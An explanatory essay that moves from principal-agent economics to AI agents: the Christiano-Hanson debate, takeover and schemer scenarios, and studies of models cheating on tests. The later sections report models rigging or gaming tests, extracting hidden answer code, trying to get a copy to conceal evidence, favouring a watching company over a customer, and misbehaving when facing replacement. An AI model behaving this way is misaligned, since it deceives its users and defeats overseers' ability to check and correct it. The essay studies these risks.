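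The owner can do better if the manager can prove part of his case. Aghion and Tirole distinguish hard information, which the owner can verify once she sees it, from soft information, which she can only treat as advice. In one of their examples, one of three projects would lose her money. She can refuse to approve any proposal until the manager proves it isn't that one, even if she doesn't know which of the other two is better. The heir to the chemicals company might likewise insist on a fixed-price building contract, which protects her from one kind of loss even if she knows no chemistry.

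The owner can also let the manager go ahead while keeping the power to stop him later at some expense. Aghion and Tirole call this contingent delegation, and count takeovers and proxy fights as examples. The expense discourages her from interfering over small matters, because she will pay it only if she would lose more by letting the project continue. But she still has to recognise a bad project before the money is spent.

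### The cost of interfering

An owner who doesn't trust her manager's proposals can study them harder. If she raises her chance of understanding the projects from 10 to 30 per cent and the manager works as hard as before, her expected profit rises from $58.6 million to $67.8 million. But he looks for projects partly because he hopes to carry out his favourite, and she will now overrule him more often. If this discourages him and his chance of understanding them falls from 90 to 60 per cent, her expected profit drops to $55.2 million, and she has spent more time.

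Monitoring doesn't always discourage a manager's initiative. Aghion and Tirole say that more checking simply makes the manager behave better when the owner and manager both know in advance what misconduct would look like, as with embezzlement. An owner can hire someone to count the cash every week without making an honest manager less inventive, but she risks discouraging him when she second-guesses his choice among legitimate projects.

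An owner's interference can also keep her ignorant, because a manager who teaches her enough to choose for herself gives up some of his real authority. If the owner stays uninformed, a manager with a 90 per cent chance of identifying his favourite project can expect 90 per cent of its benefit to him. He gains from informing her only if her favourite would give him more than that on average. In this model, the more the manager knows, the closer his aims must be to the owner's before he will explain things to her. When their aims differ too much, he may tell her more if she gives up the right to overrule him.

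An owner could promise not to interfere, but the promise isn't very believable, because once she has learned that another project is better for her, she will want to choose it. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a boss with too many subordinates is more credible, since she can't study all their work. (They add that taking up golf would not be a credible commitment.)

*Large shareholders, monitoring, and the value of the firm* (Burkart, Gromb and Panunzi, 1997) applied similar reasoning to share ownership. Suppose a manager can develop a new product over two years by giving up evenings and weekends he values at $200,000. Launching it would be worth $300,000 to him in satisfaction and reputation, and $10 million to the shareholders. If the shareholders are too scattered to interfere, he goes ahead. But suppose a large shareholder has an even chance of finding a rival who will pay $11 million for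 the finished design, leaving the manager nothing to launch. He then expects only $150,000, less than his evenings and weekends are worth to him, so he never starts. Selling a finished design would earn shareholders $1 million more than launching it, but because the manager foresees the sale, they lose the $10 million.

Dispersed ownership can therefore benefit shareholders, because it protects managers from their interference. This does not show that dispersed ownership is better on balance, because a manager whom nobody watches may use his freedom to develop products or to buy an unrelated company, and the argument does not establish which is more common.

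Kenneth Arrow had described the general dilemma in *The Limits of Organization* (1974). Giving one person authority is useful because gathering the relevant information in one place takes less communication than sending it to everybody. But people in authority make mistakes, so someone should be able to hold them responsible. If someone reviews their every decision, however, the authority has moved to the reviewer. Arrow therefore thought that reviews should be occasional, for example when results fall well below expectations. This saves an owner a great deal of time, but she still has to know what results to expect.

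### Principal costs

In 2017, the law professors Zohar Goshen and Richard Squire argued that company law had paid too much attention to the harm managers do and too little to the harm owners do. They used the term "principal costs" for the losses that arise when investors exercise control. Some of these losses come from honest mistakes. Others come from investors pursuing their own interests at each other's expense, as when one forces the sale of a good long-term investment because he needs cash this year. Managers cause losses in the same two ways, through incompetence and disloyalty.

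Goshen and Squire pointed out that nobody makes honest mistakes in Jensen and Meckling's model. The manager pursues his own interests flawlessly, and the investor never monitors more than is worthwhile. The model explains why a founder who needs money takes on outside shareholders. But a rich investor who pays for an entire company often hires a manager too, even though she doesn't need his capital. Goshen and Squire argue that she does so because she expects him to run the company better than she would.

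The owner may also misjudge the manager's work after hiring him, because she still lacks the knowledge she hired him for. After a bad year, he may tell her that the investments need more time. She may believe him and keep an incompetent manager, or doubt him and dismiss an excellent one just before his plans succeed. A manager who fears dismissal may choose investments that are easy to explain to the owner instead of the best ones.

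On this account, taking power away from shareholders reduces principal costs but increases the costs that managers cause. If giving managers slightly more control prevents $100 of owners' mistakes and allows $50 of managers' misconduct, everyone can gain. Goshen and Squire think this is why investors willingly buy shares with few or no votes in technology companies, whose plans outsiders find hard to judge. The best balance differs between companies, so they want lawmakers to let each company choose its own rules. They also predict that comparisons of many companies over a long enough period will find no general link between shareholders' power and company performance, and they say most studies fit this prediction.

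The lack of a link is weak support, as it was for Demsetz and Lehn, because these rules may make little difference. It is also awkward to argue that investors know too little to judge managers but can be trusted to choose the right rules for controlling them. Goshen and Squire could answer that a few professional investors set the price when a company first sells its shares, and that founders who propose bad rules get less money. That answer is reasonable for the first sale but less convincing twenty years later, when the founder may no longer run the company well but still have the votes to control it.

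Other writers use "principal costs" more broadly. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Moving from Agency Costs and Private Benefits of Control to Principal Costs* (2024) traces them to Jensen and Meckling's sole owner, whose perquisites make the company less valuable even though no outside shareholder loses anything. Whether those perquisites are a cost depends on whether one counts the owner's benefit from them or only the company's value. Zajac and Goranova (2026), in *When the Principal is the Firm's Problem*, treat principal costs as a subject for management research as well as legal research.

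### Owners who keep the job in the family

If unskilled managers hurt companies, companies should do worse when owners choose relatives over professional managers. Bennedsen, Nielsen and colleagues (2006) tested this in *Inside the Family Firm*, using 5,334 changes of chief executive between 1994 and 2002 at Danish companies, most of them private. They reconstructed executives' family trees from the national civil register and found that a relative by blood or marriage took over in a third of the cases.

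Simply comparing companies that passed to a relative with those that didn't would be misleading. The first group had been more profitable beforehand, and a family may prefer to hand over to a relative when it expects good years ahead. Bennedsen and his colleagues therefore grouped companies by the sex of the departing chief executive's first child. A relative took over in 39 per cent of cases if that child was a boy and 29.4 per cent if it was a girl. The two groups were otherwise similar in size, age and profitability. Since the sex of a first child is a matter of chance, any difference between them in how profits changed afterwards should come from the choice of successor.

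The change in operating profit as a percentage of assets was about one percentage point worse at companies where the first child was a boy. But a firstborn son changed the choice of successor in only about one company in ten, so the effect in those companies must have been around ten times as large. Estimates of this effect are imprecise and vary with the method, but the researchers concluded that appointing a relative reduced profitability by at least four percentage points, a large drop compared with the average of 6.5 per cent. A simple comparison of companies that appointed a relative with those that did not had shown a gap of only about 1.4 points.

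Lack of skill is a plausible explanation. Outside successors were more likely to have run a company before and to have gone to college. Relatives did especially badly in fast-growing industries and in those with highly educated workers. In industries where family successions were common, the researchers found no statistically significant difference.

Some families may also have known that profits would suffer and still preferred a son in charge. If a family owns every share, that choice resembles the sole owner's perquisites more than a mistake. The results apply only to companies whose choice depended on the sex of a child, and most family companies in the sample were small.

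More importantly, the study compares people who run companies, and an owner can supervise a company without running it. Among companies where a member of the departing chief executive's family stayed on the board, relatives still did worse than outsiders by almost the same margin. The study lacked detailed data on share ownership, but this result suggests that a family can keep a board seat and still benefit from a professional manager. The evidence therefore gives unskilled owners a good reason not to manage, but a much weaker reason to give up the power to choose the manager.

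### What non-experts can still judge

An owner doesn't need to know any chemistry to decide what she wants from a chemicals company. She can decide whether to expand it or live off the dividends, and whether she is willing to make more money by polluting a river. The managers may know better than she does how to achieve these aims, but they can't work out from their expertise what her aims are.

Only the owner can say what risks she would accept, such as a one in ten chance of losing the company for a good chance of doubling its value. But she has to get the odds from someone else, and a manager who wants to build a new plant may tell her the chance of losing the company is one in ten when he believes it is one in four. She can ask an engineer who has nothing to gain from the plant, but she then has to judge whom to believe.

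Shareholders in large companies keep a similar set of decisions for themselves. Fama and Jensen list votes on directors, auditors, mergers and new issues of shares. These votes are mostly about who runs the company, who checks the figures and what the shareholders own, rather than how to make the products. Mergers are the hardest for a non-expert, because a shareholder has to compare an offer with what the company would be worth without it.

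Fama and Jensen point to the share price as a way to judge results, because it summarises what the managers' decisions mean for present and future profits. Someone who couldn't follow the plans for a chemical plant can see that the shares fell by 8 per cent when the company announced it. The price is informative because other people have studied the plans and can make money by trading on what they know. Small shareholders therefore benefit from expertise they neither have nor pay for. The sole heir cannot judge her managers this way, because nobody trades shares in her company.

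A share price can't entirely replace an expert. If every chemicals company's shares fell by 8 per cent that day, the plant probably wasn't the reason. Outsiders may also misjudge work whose results are years away. Mustafa Ciftci, Baruch Lev and Suresh Radhakrishnan reported evidence in 2011 that investors undervalue companies that spend on research.

In the 1980s, General Electric's head office dealt with this difficulty by supervising some businesses more closely than others. Aghion and Tirole cite the business historian Alfred Chandler's observation that it gave its mature businesses little attention and ran them through budgets and bonuses. It was closely involved in aircraft engines and medical equipment, where good targets are harder to design. An owner without technical knowledge can use budgets and bonuses but can't supervise such businesses closely, so she depends most on her managers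 where results are hardest to measure.

Some investors can respond to poor results without persuading anyone else. An investor in an open-end mutual fund can redeem her shares at any time for their portion of the fund's market value. Fama and Jensen describe this as a form of partial takeover or liquidation, since each withdrawal takes assets away from the manager, which selling ordinary shares does not do. Redemption works for funds because they mostly hold securities that are easy to price and sell, whereas a chemical company can't sell a small part of a plant each time a shareholder wants to leave.

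### Why ignorance can be tolerable

Most shareholders never learn much about the companies they own, and learning more usually isn't worth their time. Suppose someone has $100,000 in savings spread equally over fifty companies. If one of them collapses, she loses $2,000, or 2 per cent of her savings. If a week of study saved her a tenth of one holding, she would gain $200.

She can safely ignore the details only because her liability is limited. Suppose the creditors of a failed company could pursue any shareholder for all its unpaid debts. Each additional company she invested in would put her house at further risk, so spreading her savings would make her less safe. She would need to watch fifty sets of managers and also know how rich the other shareholders were, because creditors would go after those who could pay. Easterbrook and Fischel argued in 1985 that limited liability removes much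 of the need to monitor either group.

Companies can also gain from having owners who know little about the business. As Fama and Jensen point out, people who are rich or willing to bear risk aren't necessarily good managers. If every owner had to help run the company, it would have to choose its managers partly for their money. Those managers might also be too cautious, because so much of their wealth would be in a single business.

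Diversification doesn't protect a shareholder from waste that is common to all companies, and limited liability only shifts some losses to creditors. When a company fails owing $30 million more than it has, its suppliers and other creditors bear that loss. Unlike a shareholder with fifty small investments, some of those suppliers may have relied on the company as their single large customer.

The heir to the chemicals company has limited liability, so her house is safe, but she is not diversified, and one bad plant could cost her most of her fortune. Her ignorance is therefore far more dangerous to her than a small shareholder's is to him. She could sell most of the company and invest the money in fifty others, but she would then have too few votes to dismiss anyone.

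## Does agency theory predict that more capable AI agents will serve people worse?

The heir to the chemicals company depends on managers who know far more than she does. People who hand work to AI agents (AI systems that act towards a goal someone has given them) may end up in the same position, as principals whose agents are more capable than any of them. In 2019 the AI researcher Paul Christiano and the economist Robin Hanson disagreed about how much this should worry people. Hanson thought the economics of principals and agents already gave a fairly reassuring answer.

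### Christiano's two fears

Most of a modern AI system's behaviour comes from training rather than from rules written by developers. The system tries many things and gets a score for each, and an automatic process adjusts it to score higher. In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) expected training to work much better for goals that are easy to measure. For example, a police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging victims from reporting it. A system that can try a huge number of strategies will find whichever one lowers the number most.

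People can respond by choosing better measures, and Christiano thought this would work for a while. He feared that the corrections would eventually become too complicated for people to work out, and that they would have to leave that job to AI systems as well. In one of his examples, shareholders own increasingly profitable companies and try to use the profits to change the world, but their advisers only manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect.

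His second fear was that training would produce systems that seek influence for their own purposes. Such a system would do well in training because a good score is a way to gain influence, so the score would not distinguish it from a system that shared its designers' goals. It might behave well for years, until a war or natural disaster gave it and others like it a chance to take control. Christiano wrote that he did not know how often training would produce such systems. Influence is useful for many different goals, which suggests that these systems could be common. But training changes a system gradually, so the system might settle on roughly the right aims before it was clever enough to seek influence successfully.

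The first fear resembles a problem in agency theory. Holmström and Milgrom's factory manager neglected his machines because the company paid him only for orders. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites principal-agent models for the point that rewarding a measurable proxy can lead an agent away from the principal's real aims. But the factory's owner lost some money, whereas Christiano was worried about people losing control of the future.

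### Hanson's monarch

Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, replied that a large literature on agency does not support this fear. Agents can earn an agency rent, a gain beyond the minimum needed to hire them, because the principal can't see everything they know and do. The principal may also get less of what he wants. Hanson found it plausible that both the rent and this loss grow roughly in line with the value of the work.

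Suppose an agent's work is worth $100 million, and the principal loses $10 million of that to rents and failures. If a more capable agent produces twice as much and the losses double too, the principal keeps $180 million instead of $90 million. He would be worse off only if the losses rose to more than $110 million. Hanson knew of nothing in the literature that predicts such an increase.

Hanson listed several things that make agency relations harder, including hidden information, noisy results, agents who are hard to replace and agents who can easily coordinate with one another, but he did not list intelligence. Economists usually assume that agents are perfectly rational, which Hanson called infinitely smart, yet the rents and failures in their models are typically modest.

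Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old king or queen who needs people to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child does worse by choosing abler ministers, and suspected that the child does better. His suspicion holds in Aghion and Tirole's model as long as a bad project does the owner no harm, because an owner who understands nothing then gains when her manager knows more. Hanson concluded that anyone who thinks AI agents are radically different has to argue for it.

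Hanson's argument holds "all else equal", but all else may not be equal for AI agents. An agent much more capable than its principal is probably also harder to observe and replace, and both difficulties are on his list. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's reply to Hanson also pointed out that a model in which every agent is already perfectly rational cannot show what happens when agents become smarter.

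### Who punishes the minister?

In *And the AI would have got away with it too, if*, Armstrong (2019) answered the example of the young monarch with historical cases. Richard III, the protector of Edward V of England, deposed the boy and probably had him killed. Athitayawong became king of Ayutthaya, in what is now Thailand, at about ten, and his main administrator deposed him after 36 days. In China, the Empress Dowager Cixi put the Guangxu Emperor under house arrest, although he was an adult by then.

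Armstrong argued that economists mostly study agents in places with strong institutions. A manager who steals the company's money can go to prison, so he usually takes something smaller. Richard III faced no court that could punish him. Hanson's argument therefore depends on institutions or rivals being able to stop AI agents from abusing their power, and Armstrong did not think people could count on that.

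Armstrong's list of deposed rulers is a selected sample, as another commenter objected. Testing whether a gap in ability is dangerous would require comparing how often ministers deposed child rulers and adult ones, which Armstrong did not try to do. But his examples do show that an agent can take everything from a principal, a possibility the usual economic models leave out. Hanson was also talking about averages. If nine able ministers each make their kingdom richer and a tenth seizes the throne, abler ministers may have raised the average income of kingdoms even though the tenth monarch was deposed.

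### Ordinary rents, put to other uses

In 2020 Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson examined what agency theory could say about both sides. They asked Christiano whether his story required enormous agency rents, and he said it did not. In his story, AI agents would earn ordinary rents because their aims would differ somewhat from people's and nobody could watch them perfectly. The great harm would come later, from what they did with the wealth and influence they gained. Similarly, if an employee saves her wages, buys a gun and shoots her employer, the harm to the employer is not an agency rent.

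Suppose people have wealth of 100, which grows by 3 per cent a year. AI agents have saved 1 from their rents, and because they spend very little, their savings grow by 10 per cent a year. After seventy years each group has about 790. People are nearly eight times as rich as at the start, but they own only half of the total wealth. After a hundred years they own about an eighth, although they have become richer every year and no single rent was ever large.

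This example assumes that AI agents can keep what they earn. Hanson noted that their owners could take most of it, as slave owners took most of what slaves earned above subsistence. He and Christiano agreed that only agency rents would make the AI systems themselves rich. The size of those rents is uncertain. They tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, but AI agents are easy to copy, and competition among the copies could keep rents low.

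If Christiano feared how ordinary rents would later be used, Hanson's evidence that rents are modest does not count against that fear. Hanson's different reading was understandable, and Carlier and Davidson called it reasonable, because the original post described measures diverging from what they were meant to track and people getting richer only "for a while".

### A mine owner who has thought of everything

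Carlier and Davidson also looked for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent. They searched extensively and consulted several contract theorists, but found only two papers. Economists who study gaps in ability usually assume the reverse, with a sophisticated company exploiting an ordinary person's mistakes.

Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) argue in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* that people should use standard agency theory to understand AI agents that have private information and aims of their own. They illustrate the theory with a gold mine, where a good find is worth $2,000 and a poor one $500. A miner has a two-thirds chance of a good find if he works hard and a one-third chance if he shirks, and the owner can't see which he does. If she pays him nothing extra for success, he shirks and she expects $1,000. If she pays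 him a $100 bonus for a good find, he works hard and she expects about $1,433 after the bonus.

In this example, the owner knows that the miner can work or shirk, knows the odds, and can recognise a good find. Now suppose the miner can also cheaply make poor ore look like a good find by sprinkling it with bought gold dust. He can then shirk and collect the $100 every time. The owner expects $900, less than she would have had with no bonus. If she had thought of the trick, she would have had the ore tested before paying.

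Agency models usually assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent. Carlier and Davidson considered this the main gap between agency theory and the worry that an AI agent will do something nobody foresaw. In an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to stop the oceans from becoming more acidic, and it succeeds with a chemical reaction that uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the air. A principal who had foreseen that possibility would have ruled it out.

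A few economists have modelled principals who are unaware of some actions, but Carlier and Davidson doubted that anyone would learn much about AI from such models, because the result follows almost directly from the assumption. The mine owner loses money because she is assumed not to have thought of gold dust, and we can't learn from the example how many other tricks she has missed.

Hanson replied that thousands of critiques say economic theory rests on unproven assumptions and gives different answers when the assumptions change, and that one could say the same of any theory in any field. He argued that ordinary agency relations are full of things the principal has not thought of, so if the standard models missed much of importance for that reason, economists would have had good cause to build better ones. He added that supply and demand is also a simple model whose conclusions follow quickly,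 and people find it very useful. He also complained that Carlier and Davidson had overstated his position, since he had only said who should bear the burden of proof.

He is right that a theory can be useful even if one of its assumptions is false, but Carlier and Davidson's objection is narrower than the one he answered. The disputed question is what happens when the agent is much more capable than the principal and can do things the principal has not imagined. Most of these models exclude both conditions by assumption, so the modest losses they find are weak evidence about that case. Nor are they evidence that the losses would be large. Agency theory as it stands does not predict whether more capable AI agents will serve people better or worse.

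### The monarch and the eight-year-old

In a guest post for Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra described a child in a worse position than Hanson's monarch. An eight-year-old inherits a company worth $1 trillion and has no trusted adult. The child has to hire a chief executive, who will also manage the fortune and make the decisions a parent would. The child has no references or employment records to check, and so has to devise an interview or a work trial.

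Some of the applicants are saints, who want what is best for the child in the long run. Others are sycophants, who will do whatever pleases the child now. The rest are schemers, who want the company for their own purposes. The child could ask for a business plan, but could not tell a good plan from one that only sounds good. The child could choose the applicant whose decisions are most like an eight-year-old's, but that would ruin the company. Or the child could let each applicant run the company for a while, then hire the one who produced the most happiness and the most money in the bank. A sycophant would try to do well in that trial, and so would a schemer who planned to change course once hired.

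Cotra uses the hiring process to represent training, which mostly judges an AI system by its behaviour. Hanson expects the monarch to benefit from more capable ministers, while Cotra expects greater ability to make the wrong chief executive more dangerous. They disagree about whether the child can tell loyal candidates from those who only appear loyal.

Suppose a loyal chief executive of ordinary ability would add $10 billion a year to the fortune, a disloyal one would take $10 billion a year away, and someone twice as able would double either figure. A child who can recognise loyalty gains $10 billion a year from an ordinary chief executive and $20 billion from an abler one. For a child who can't, the expected result depends on how many of the applicants are loyal. If 70 per cent are, the child expects to gain $4 billion a year from an ordinary chief executive and $8 billion from an abler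 one, so Hanson is still right. If only 30 per cent are, the child expects to lose $4 billion a year with an ordinary chief executive and $8 billion with an abler one, so greater ability leaves the child worse off.

So Cotra's conclusion requires both that the child can't judge the candidates and that loyal candidates are fairly scarce or disloyal ones do more harm than loyal ones do good. Cotra reports that people disagree about this second condition. Optimists tend to think that the easiest way for a system to score well is to do roughly what its designers intended, so training will usually produce something like a saint. Pessimists think that schemers are easier to find through training. Optimists also hope to reward AI systems for reporting each other's misconduct, while pessimists expect schemers to cooperate against people, a danger that Hanson also lists. Agency theory can't settle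 how common saints are, because its models start from an agent whose preferences are already given.

### Flawed goals in simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tried to measure part of this directly in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. They studied how reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in its goal, changes with capability. Their four simulations covered road traffic, the response to COVID, insulin doses for a diabetic patient, and the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine flawed goals, trained systems on them, and judged the results by what the goals were supposed to achieve. Their main measure of capability was the size of the network.

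In five of the nine cases, more capable systems did worse by the intended standard, and in four of those five their behaviour changed suddenly once they reached a certain size. In one case, the system controlled some of the cars joining a motorway. The researchers wanted short journeys but rewarded a high average speed. Smaller networks let the cars join, which slowed the others slightly, but larger networks stopped them on the slip road for good. If twenty cars drive at 60 miles an hour and one stands still, their average speed is 57, which is higher than if all twenty-one drove at 50, even though the stopped car never finishes its journey.

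However, a flawed goal does no harm if the best way to achieve it also achieves the real one. In Riverraid, the flawed goal was to stay alive while shooting as little as possible, but the researchers wanted a high score. Larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and usually scored more.

These were small systems in simulated worlds, and nobody changed the goal when the results got worse, whereas a principal in agency theory would at least try to. The study shows that greater capability can make an uncorrected mistake in a goal more harmful, but it provides little evidence about how quickly people would notice the mistake.

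### Do abler language models cheat more?

Most recent experiments use AI agents, built on large language models, that write programs and then run tests to check them. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered these tests to contradict the written instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. More capable models generally cheated more, and GPT-5, the strongest model tried, cheated on 76 per cent of one set of tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older, less capable Claude Sonnet 3.7. On another set of tasks, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent.

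That study counted only successful cheating. A weak model that tries to cheat and fails looks honest, so some of the increase with capability may reflect skill rather than willingness.

In *EvilGenie*, Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025) looked for cheating on difficult programming problems that models could also solve honestly. In their May 2026 update, they found no significant trend in cheating over time across all the models and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models. They warned that cheating may have moved to harder tasks, because newer models can solve more of the problems honestly. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) found some support for this, since models that almost never cheated on his standard tasks cheated more on harder versions.

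Thaman's cheating rates for thirteen models ranged from zero for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 per cent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. In one task, R1-Zero had to train a small prediction program and report its accuracy. It read the script that would check its work, saw that the script never opened the program, and submitted an empty file with invented results. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same design and initial training, cheated in only 0.6 per cent of cases. In the later stages of training, its developers mostly showed it good examples, whereas they trained R1-Zero by rewarding results. The two models also differ in other ways, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of such tests, calls the comparison suggestive. The review also declines to infer from different models' cheating rates that larger or stronger models generally cheat more.

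*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) found less apparent reward hacking in stronger models, the opposite of what Christiano's argument might lead one to expect. The study gave AI agents thirty large programming tasks, with visible tests for each feature and hidden tests for whether the features worked together. Every model did nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones. The study treats the gap between the two scores as a measure of reward hacking, and some cases are clear, such as a supposed compiler of 2,900 lines that just stored the test answers. But a model that honestly builds a database whose parts don't work together would show the same kind of gap, so the smaller gaps of stronger models may only mean that they are better programmers. The gap also grew with the size of the task, and people are likely to give more capable systems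 larger tasks.

*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) compared models across 21 games with planted loopholes and found that a model's cheating in one setting did not predict its cheating in another. Together, the studies don't show that cheating rises or falls steadily with capability. Training, instructions and task difficulty all seem to matter, and each study varies them differently.

A clear rise in cheating would not settle the dispute with Hanson, because he was asking whether people end up better off. Suppose an old model solves 40 of 100 tasks honestly and cheats on 2, while a new one solves 80 honestly and cheats on 8. If the cheating produces nothing useful but does no harm, the new model is twice as useful. If every cheat goes undetected and does as much damage as ten honest solutions are worth, the old model's net value is 20 honest solutions and the new model's is zero.

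### GPT-5.6 Sol

The organisation METR, which tests AI models, ran into a different difficulty when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, the test has more than a hundred coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, and METR normally counts a run as a failure if the model broke the rules. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on what METR did with such runs:

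| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | not given |

METR considered none of these a robust measurement. OpenAI had to approve the text of the report, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. METR judged from other test scores and the long-term trend that the model was not significantly more capable than the best existing ones. The record rate of detected cheating therefore came without a large jump in capability, which is another reason to doubt that capability alone explains the rate.

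The table also shows why it is hard to ask whether abler models cheat more. A researcher needs a measure of ability that does not depend on cheating, and here the two were tangled together. The user of an AI agent has the same trouble if the only evidence of good work is a test that the AI agent may have rigged.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that the misconduct was so easy to see, because a company that detects and reports this much would probably also notice something worse. It said it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, since they could have learned to avoid detection. OpenAI had already told METR about incidents where the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. A low cheating rate could therefore come from one of Cotra's saints or from a competent schemer. METR thinks telling the two apart would take deep access to a developer's internal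 systems, which the usual pre-release tests do not provide.

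## Which assumptions hold when people set goals for more capable AI systems?

Economists developed agency theory to describe people who work for other people. A manager likes money and leisure, knows roughly what counts as decent behaviour, and loses something if the board dismisses him. Economists seldom state these assumptions because they are true of nearly every manager. Someone who sets a goal for an AI agent can't rely on any of them. But she has advantages that no shareholder had, such as being able to give the same job to the same agent a thousand times and compare the results.

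### One user or a whole public

In companies, free riding helps explain why shareholders who could outvote their managers seldom do. This problem doesn't arise when one person gives one AI agent a job. If she asks it to find a cheaper electricity supplier and dislikes its choice, she can cancel the switch without anyone else's support. Like the heir to the chemicals company, she has full control but still needs a way to judge the work.

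The problem returns when the job affects other people. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) call an AI system directly aligned if it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, and socially aligned if its goals also take account of everyone it affects. In one of their examples, Mark builds a system that recommends posts on a social network and tells it to maximise users' engagement, but the system also makes politics more polarised. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed, because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the system is doing what its operator wants, and only social alignment has failed.

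Like the Pennsylvania Railroad's shareholders, each person affected by the polarisation may lose too little to justify paying for a campaign against it. But the shareholders at least had votes and could sell their shares.

Members of the public may also disagree about what they want. Most shareholders would like their company to be worth more, whatever else they care about. But suppose three residents have to choose a goal for the AI system that runs their town's traffic lights. The first ranks fast journeys first, then quiet streets, then clean air. The second ranks quiet streets first, then clean air, then fast journeys. The third ranks clean air first, then fast journeys, then quiet streets. Two of the three prefer fast journeys to quiet streets, two prefer quiet streets to clean air, and two prefer clean air to fast journeys. Whichever goal they choose, a majority would prefer a different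 one.

Condorcet noticed this in 1785, and Kenneth Arrow later proved that, under fairly mild conditions, no method of combining people's rankings avoids the problem unless one person decides everything. Korinek and Balwit therefore propose a more limited standard for social alignment. An AI system should respect the rankings that nearly everyone shares, such as that it is good to save lives, and society has to settle the rest through politics or leave it to individual freedom. Larger groups are likely to have fewer rankings that everyone shares.

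### Several principals at once

An AI agent with a single user may still have other principals. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) describes a buyer and a seller whose AI agents negotiate a price, when the same company developed and operates both agents. The buyer's and seller's interests conflict, and the company may have commercial interests of its own.

LaCroix (2026) argues in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* that it makes no sense to call an AI system aligned without saying with whom. One of his examples is software that predicts where crimes will happen. It learns from arrest records, which measure police activity better than crime. Districts that the police patrolled heavily in the past have more arrests on record, so the software sends more officers there, and they make more arrests. The police may be satisfied with this, but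 the residents of those districts have the most to lose and the least chance of correcting it.

LaCroix expects alignment to become harder as AI systems become more general, spread to more uses and affect more kinds of people. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, has a precise task, and few people have a direct stake in how it does it. A general assistant has to serve schools, hospitals and newspapers, whose users want different things. LaCroix illustrates this claim about the structure of the problem with a few examples but doesn't test it.

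LaCroix concludes that alignment is mainly a question for institutions rather than engineers. His conclusion is persuasive for disputes between the police and the residents. But a user whose AI agent lies to her has a problem even if nobody else is affected, and better ways to settle disputes between principals would not solve it. LaCroix himself counts hidden information as a separate source of misalignment.

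In an early experiment on AI agents with two principals, *Of Models and Tin Men*, Phelps and Ranson (2023) told OpenAI's language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to make purchases in the best interests of an online shop's customers while also representing a company. In one scenario, the company was Shell Oil, and the instructions described the models as deeply committed to its profits and as believers in fossil fuels. The customer had $50,000 and strongly preferred an electric car, and the models had to choose between a $40,000 Tesla and a $50,000 petrol Porsche and explain their choice. Phelps and Ranson varied whether the instructions promised to show this explanation to the customer, to Shell, to both or to neither.

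GPT-4 chose the Porsche in nearly every trial. GPT-3.5 almost always chose the Tesla if Shell would not see the explanation, but chose the Porsche in 62 to 77 per cent of its usable answers if Shell would see it. In the other scenario, the models represented OpenAI and its ethical guidelines, and the customer preferred a Nazi propaganda film to a romantic comedy. Both models chose the comedy every time, so overriding a customer isn't always a failure.

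Phelps and Ranson ran 960 trials and saw clear evidence of a conflict between principal and agent. But they wrote far more about Shell's values than the customer's into the instructions, as a deliberate substitute for training, so GPT-4 may simply have followed the more emphatic of two conflicting orders. Both models they tested, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, are also long out of date. More interestingly, GPT-3.5 served the customer worse when the company was watching, so greater openness towards one principal can harm another.

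### Motives and pay

The founder in Jensen and Meckling's model already enjoys perquisites before anyone buys his shares. Economists take such tastes as given and ask which contract would best allow for them. Korinek and Balwit point out that AI developers must first work out how to give the agent its goals. LaCroix thinks there is no inherent conflict between developers and an AI system, because the system has no values except the objectives they program. He thinks conflict arises because nobody can specify an objective completely.

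Developers shape a system's behaviour through training, but training can also produce aims they did not choose, so their task is not necessarily easier than an employer's. Rauba and colleagues cite experiments in which language models pursued goals nobody had explicitly given them. They also describe simulations in which leading models learned that they were about to be replaced and faced a conflict of goals. Models from across the industry misbehaved, and were reliable only when there was neither a conflict nor a threat. Researchers set up these situations to test the models, so the results are weak evidence of how often such conflicts arise in ordinary work.

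AI systems also differ from human agents in how far others can shape their goals. Korinek and Balwit note that parents, managers and military leaders all try to instil goals in other people. Employers can't remove a worker's dislike of hard work, so they use pay to get around it. Developers can change far more about an AI system than an employer can change about a worker, but not everything.

The assumption that pay motivates agents is harder to carry over to AI. In Rauba and colleagues' example, a gold miner finds digging tiring but works harder for a $100 bonus because he has uses for the money. Kolt points out that AI agents don't value money by default. Developers might train them to value it, but the philosopher Matthew Oliver observed that an AI program with its own resources to protect would have the conflict of interest that agency law tries to solve.

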